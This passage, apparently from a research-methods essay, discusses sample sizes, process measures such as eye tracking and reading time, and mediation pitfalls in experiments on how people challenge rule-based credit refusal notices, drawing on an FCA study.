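Halving the interaction quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, and a realistic interaction may be small. If the rule causes a 12-point drop and the question about the rule reverses half of it, the interaction is 6 points. A 5-point difference between two groups would need about 2,850 people in total, a quarter as many as a 5-point interaction.

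The FCA's annex gives a planned sample of 2,215 people per group for the credit experiment. The aim was to detect a 5-point difference between two groups, with a stricter significance test to allow for three comparisons. In a two-by-two design, groups of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 5.7 points.

In the eight-version experiment, researchers can pool the versions with and without filler to test whether the rule changes the effect of the unused facts. Each of the four groups then contains two versions, so 1,430 people per version, still about 11,400 in total, would be enough to detect a 5-point interaction. Measuring the interaction with the same precision separately for notices with and without filler would require twice as many people.

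Collecting people's age and sex won't reduce these numbers much. In the FCA's comparison of notices with and without the rule, adjusting for both reduced the unexplained spread in Scenario 4 answers only from 0.473 to 0.471. Asking each person about more cases helps more. If two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, averaging four of them cuts the variance to (1 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 40% of its original value, so each cell needs about 1,140 people instead of 2,850. But the extra answers reduce only the uncertainty about people, so the experiment still needs enough cases.

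### Recording how people reach a decision

Challenge rates show what people decided, and other measures can give clues about how they got there. Each measure has a different weakness.

The simplest measure is the time people spend on each notice. At about 240 words a minute, a 19-word rule takes around five seconds to read. If people who see the rule spend no longer on the notice than people who don't, they have either skipped it or saved time elsewhere, perhaps by stopping once they found a match. If they spend much longer, they may be weighing the rule or struggling with it. Time alone can't show which explanation is right in either case.

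Eye tracking shows where people look. Someone who reads the rule, looks at the collection account and then answers is probably checking whether the rule applies. Someone who never looks at the income can't have weighed it unless they remember it from earlier, but looking at it doesn't prove that they weighed it. A cheaper method, which works online, hides each fact behind a box that people open with the mouse. But opening boxes takes effort, so people may examine fewer facts than they would in an ordinary letter.

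To test working memory directly, researchers could ask some participants to remember an eight-digit number while they judge each notice. If errors go undetected because working memory is full, filler should reduce error detection more in these participants than in the others. The comparison has to use filler because results with the rule would be ambiguous. People with little memory to spare might find a rule hard to process, or they might rely on it more because matching a rule is easier than weighing an entire record.

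Ratings of mental effort are easy to collect after each notice, but they can test only the working-memory version of the load account.

Finally, researchers can ask people to explain in their own words why they accepted or challenged the decision. "I do have an account from last year, so fair enough" suggests rule-following, while "they must know what they're doing" suggests deference. "It's harsh, but it's their money" suggests that the person saw the flaw and thought the lender was entitled to its rule. Two people who don't know which notice each participant saw could sort the answers independently. The answers still only show what people say their reasons were, and some will be explanations they came up with after deciding.

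The timing matters because people can learn what to look for from a list of possible reasons. The FCA's annex shows that people in the credit experiment saw the list straight after their first challenge, and from then on they knew what a rule error could look like. The researchers randomised the order of the scenarios, so this doesn't make the groups unequal at the start. But seeing the list may have helped people with later decisions, and the rule might do more harm to someone who receives a single letter and no list.

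### Why measuring a step doesn't show that it matters

Suppose the eye tracking gives a neat result. Stating the rule reduces the share of people who look at the income from 80% to 60%. Of those who look, 80% challenge the refusal, compared with 40% of those who don't. It is tempting to conclude that the rule does harm by stopping people from looking. Researchers call such an intermediate step a mediator, and a standard calculation multiplies the two differences:

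0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, or 8 points

That would account for two-thirds of a 12-point fall. But the researchers randomised only who saw the rule, not who looked at the income. People who look may be more careful or more suspicious, and might have challenged the refusal anyway. Others may have stopped looking because they had already decided to accept. In either case, making everybody look could leave the number of challenges unchanged, but the calculation would still give 8 points, even with more participants.

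A stronger test would change the mediator itself by requiring a random half of participants to open the income box before answering. If the rule does just as much harm in that half, failing to look at the income can't be the main cause. If the harm disappears, looking probably matters, although requiring people to open the box may also suggest to them that income is important. Asking "Is this a good rule?" has the same advantage over asking people afterwards whether they thought about the rule, because the researchers decide who gets the question.

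### What the existing credit data could still show

Some questions might be answerable with the individual responses from the FCA's credit experiment, without a new experiment. The FCA has published a data dictionary describing these responses, but they don't appear to be available to download. In July 2026, the FCA's page for the study linked only to the research note and its annex, and the FCA's A–Z of published data didn't list the experiment in July 2025. The FCA answers freedom of information requests about data it holds, so another researcher might be able to get an anonymised copy by requesting one.

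A researcher with each person's answers could test directly whether the rule reduced challenges to rule errors more than challenges to the input error. They could also compare how many people challenged the input error but accepted the refusal in Scenario 4, with and without the rule. The published averages give only a minimum for those counts.

The data couldn't answer some other questions. The data dictionary has a variable for whether challengers picked the right reason, but none for the reasons people gave when they accepted or the order in which they saw the scenarios. Without the order, the data couldn't show whether the list of reasons taught people to find later errors.

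Completion time, recorded as a single total for the whole experiment, could help identify people who clicked through without reading. Someone who finished in two minutes can't have given much thought to five profiles, five messages and the questions that followed. If most of the people who disputed the correct refusal in Scenario 2 were this fast, the experiment's false alarms would mostly be careless clicks, and it would provide even less evidence about deference.

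Comparing the groups' median total times would also be worthwhile. The five rules total roughly 150 words, so reading them should add a little over half a minute. If the rule group took no longer than the combination group, its members must have skipped the rules or spent less time on something else, as rule-following predicts. But the total time also includes breaks and the comprehension and attitude questions, so it can't show whether a person saved time on the applicant's profile or on a later question about annual income.
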